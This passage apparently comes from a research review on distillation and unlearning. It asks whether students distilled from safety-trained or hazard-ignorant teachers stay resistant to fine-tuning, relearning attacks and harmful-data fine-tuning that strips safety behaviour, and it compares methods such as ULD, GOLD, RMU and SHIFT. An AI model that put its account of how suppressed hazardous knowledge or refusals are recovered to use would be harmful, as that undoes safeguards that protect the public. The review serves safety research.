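ULD, a simpler method, pairs tokens by position and compares their probabilities after sorting them from largest to smallest, regardless of which tokens they belong to. Suppose the teacher gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 and a harmful answer 0.1, and the student does the reverse. After sorting, both models have the values 0.9 and 0.1, so the ULD loss is zero. This explains why the method failed to transfer the teacher's refusals.

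GOLD helped both Llama students, but less than on-policy distillation had helped SmolLM2. Compared with ordinary safety training, distillation prevented 57% of the rise in attack success for SmolLM2, 46% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 29% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller benefit could come from the change of family, the larger size or both. Some resistance still passed between families, so the transfer doesn't require a shared starting model, unlike most reported cases of subliminal learning.

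Shang and colleagues also distilled SafeLM, a text-only model, into a model that reads images and text. Fine-tuning on science questions with pictures raised the success rate of attacks on the student from 0% to 8.8%, and on a model with ordinary safety training from 0% to 33.3%. The student had also trained on general image instructions that the other model didn't receive, so SafeLM may not account for the whole difference.

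### When the new data is harmful

Fine-tuning on mathematics is a mild test because the data doesn't train models to comply with harmful requests. For a harder test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and unsafe answers. They tested the models on 500 new harmful questions from the same collection, which produced much higher rates of unsafe answers than the four sets above.

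With no harmful training data, the on-policy SmolLM2 student gave unsafe answers to 21.4% of the questions, compared with 38.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, the figures were 51.0% and 57.4%, a gap of about twice its standard error, so the difference could partly be due to chance. At 20% and above, the two models performed about equally.

The safety-pretrained model was much more resistant, with a rate of 23.2% with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%. The on-policy student therefore learned to resist some side effects of harmless fine-tuning, but did not acquire most of the teacher's resistance to training that directly rewards unsafe answers.

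### Reconciling the two studies

Lee and colleagues' results seem to suggest that copying outputs can't make a model robust if the model already has the unwanted skill, while Shang and colleagues' results seem to suggest that it can. But all of Shang and colleagues' students started from models with standard pretraining, and the two studies mostly used different fine-tuning data.

| Student's starting weights | Fine-tuned on unrelated text | Fine-tuned on the unwanted material |
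|---|---|---|
| Model with the unwanted skill | Better than ordinary safety training, worse than the teacher (Shang and colleagues) | Regains the skill quickly (Lee and colleagues); no advantage over ordinary safety training at 20% harmful data (Shang and colleagues) |
| Random weights | Neither study tested this | About as resistant as a teacher that never had the skill (Lee and colleagues) |

The studies are consistent if on-policy distillation changes how a student uses its existing abilities without removing them. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems does little to train harmful answers directly, so new refusals can survive it if they depend on weights that mathematics text hardly affects. Fine-tuning on harmful examples trains the old behaviour directly, and the student's starting weights make that behaviour easy to recover. This explanation is speculative, but Chen and colleagues' score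 could help to test it. If it is right, on-policy distillation should have concentrated its changes on weights that harmful prompts use and mathematics problems don't, and done so more than off-policy distillation.

Of these studies, an experiment on hazardous biology by Shang and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. They used a model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher and Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model with standard pretraining, as the student. They compared the student with a version of Zephyr treated with RMU, an unlearning method. The table gives accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%, and average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

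| Model | Biology before mathematics fine-tuning | Biology after | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, from filtered data | 24.6 | 25.2 | 42.2 |
| Zephyr, unlearned by RMU | 28.1 | 36.3 | 56.9 |
| Zephyr, distilled from the teacher | 31.3 | 32.0 | 51.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the distilled student had forgotten a little less than the RMU model, but its score stayed almost the same afterwards, while the RMU model regained about 8 points. This is a good result for distillation, but the fine-tuning data was again mathematics. Zephyr had the hazardous knowledge before it imitated a teacher that never had it, and the student that quickly relearned Korean was trained in the same way. Fine-tuning both versions of Zephyr on biology text would show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that much of it would return.

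*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) presents an apparent exception to the role of starting weights. Its method, SHIFT, distils new outputs into a model that still has the unwanted knowledge. Luong and Chen report that the resulting model stays close to one that never learned the material, even under relearning attacks. SHIFT applies to knowledge gained in fine-tuning, and it assumes that the developers still have the weights from before that fine-tuning.

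Suppose fine-tuning moved the weights by 4 units in a direction that the wanted data supports and by 2 in a direction that only the unwanted data supports. SHIFT moves the weights halfway back, to 2 and 1, and then briefly trains the model on the wanted data, which restores the 4 but leaves the 1. Training on the wanted data alone would have given 4 and 0, so the model has moved halfway from the fine-tuned weights to that target, and doubling the change would reach it. SHIFT uses the changes in the model's predictions to calculate new target probabilities. It then discards this model, distils the targets into the fine-tuned one and repeats the process.

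Luong and Chen's proof treats a model's outputs as a linear function of its weights, which is a reasonable approximation when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Under this assumption, training the model to match the right outputs also gives it the right weights, so the gap that Lee and colleagues found can't arise. But Korean made up half of the pretraining data in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so learning it probably changed the weights far too much for the approximation to hold. Distilling into the original model may therefore be enough to remove something it learned recently, but not a skill it learned in pretraining.

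### Harder tests of resistance

Later work on unlearning supports the view that a good score before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how a model behaves afterwards. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared versions of a model with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material and found that some relearned more than others. In one test, the unlearning method *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and normal performance, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven other methods. It still did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten material.

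Chen and colleagues also tested models that had never trained on the text the other models were made to forget. They measured extraction strength, which reflects how much of that text a model can reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on forgotten and retained text together raised the score of a 1-billion-parameter model unlearned by RMU from 0.11 to 0.74, but it raised the score of a model that had never trained on the forgotten text only from 0.06 to 0.07. This experiment doesn't involve distillation, but it confirms that two models with similar starting scores can differ greatly in how fast they learn the text during fine-tuning.

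The attacker's choice of optimiser can matter too. Like UNDO, *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) mixes a model's weights with random ones. Its versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were about as vulnerable as those from existing methods when the attacker used Adam, a common optimiser. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient can still produce a large step. In the two-weight example, the suppressed model gains 2,500 times as much as the untrained one in the first step of plain gradient descent. With Adam, the first step changes u by the same amount in both models, and the suppressed model gains only 50 times as much.

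Longer attacks would also be informative. Lee and colleagues attacked the random-start student in their language experiment with about 8 million tokens of Korean, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their much larger filtered models with up to 300 million tokens of biology text. No student can resist indefinitely, since enough data can teach a model Korean from scratch. The useful measure is how much less training it takes to restore a skill than to teach it to a model that never had it.
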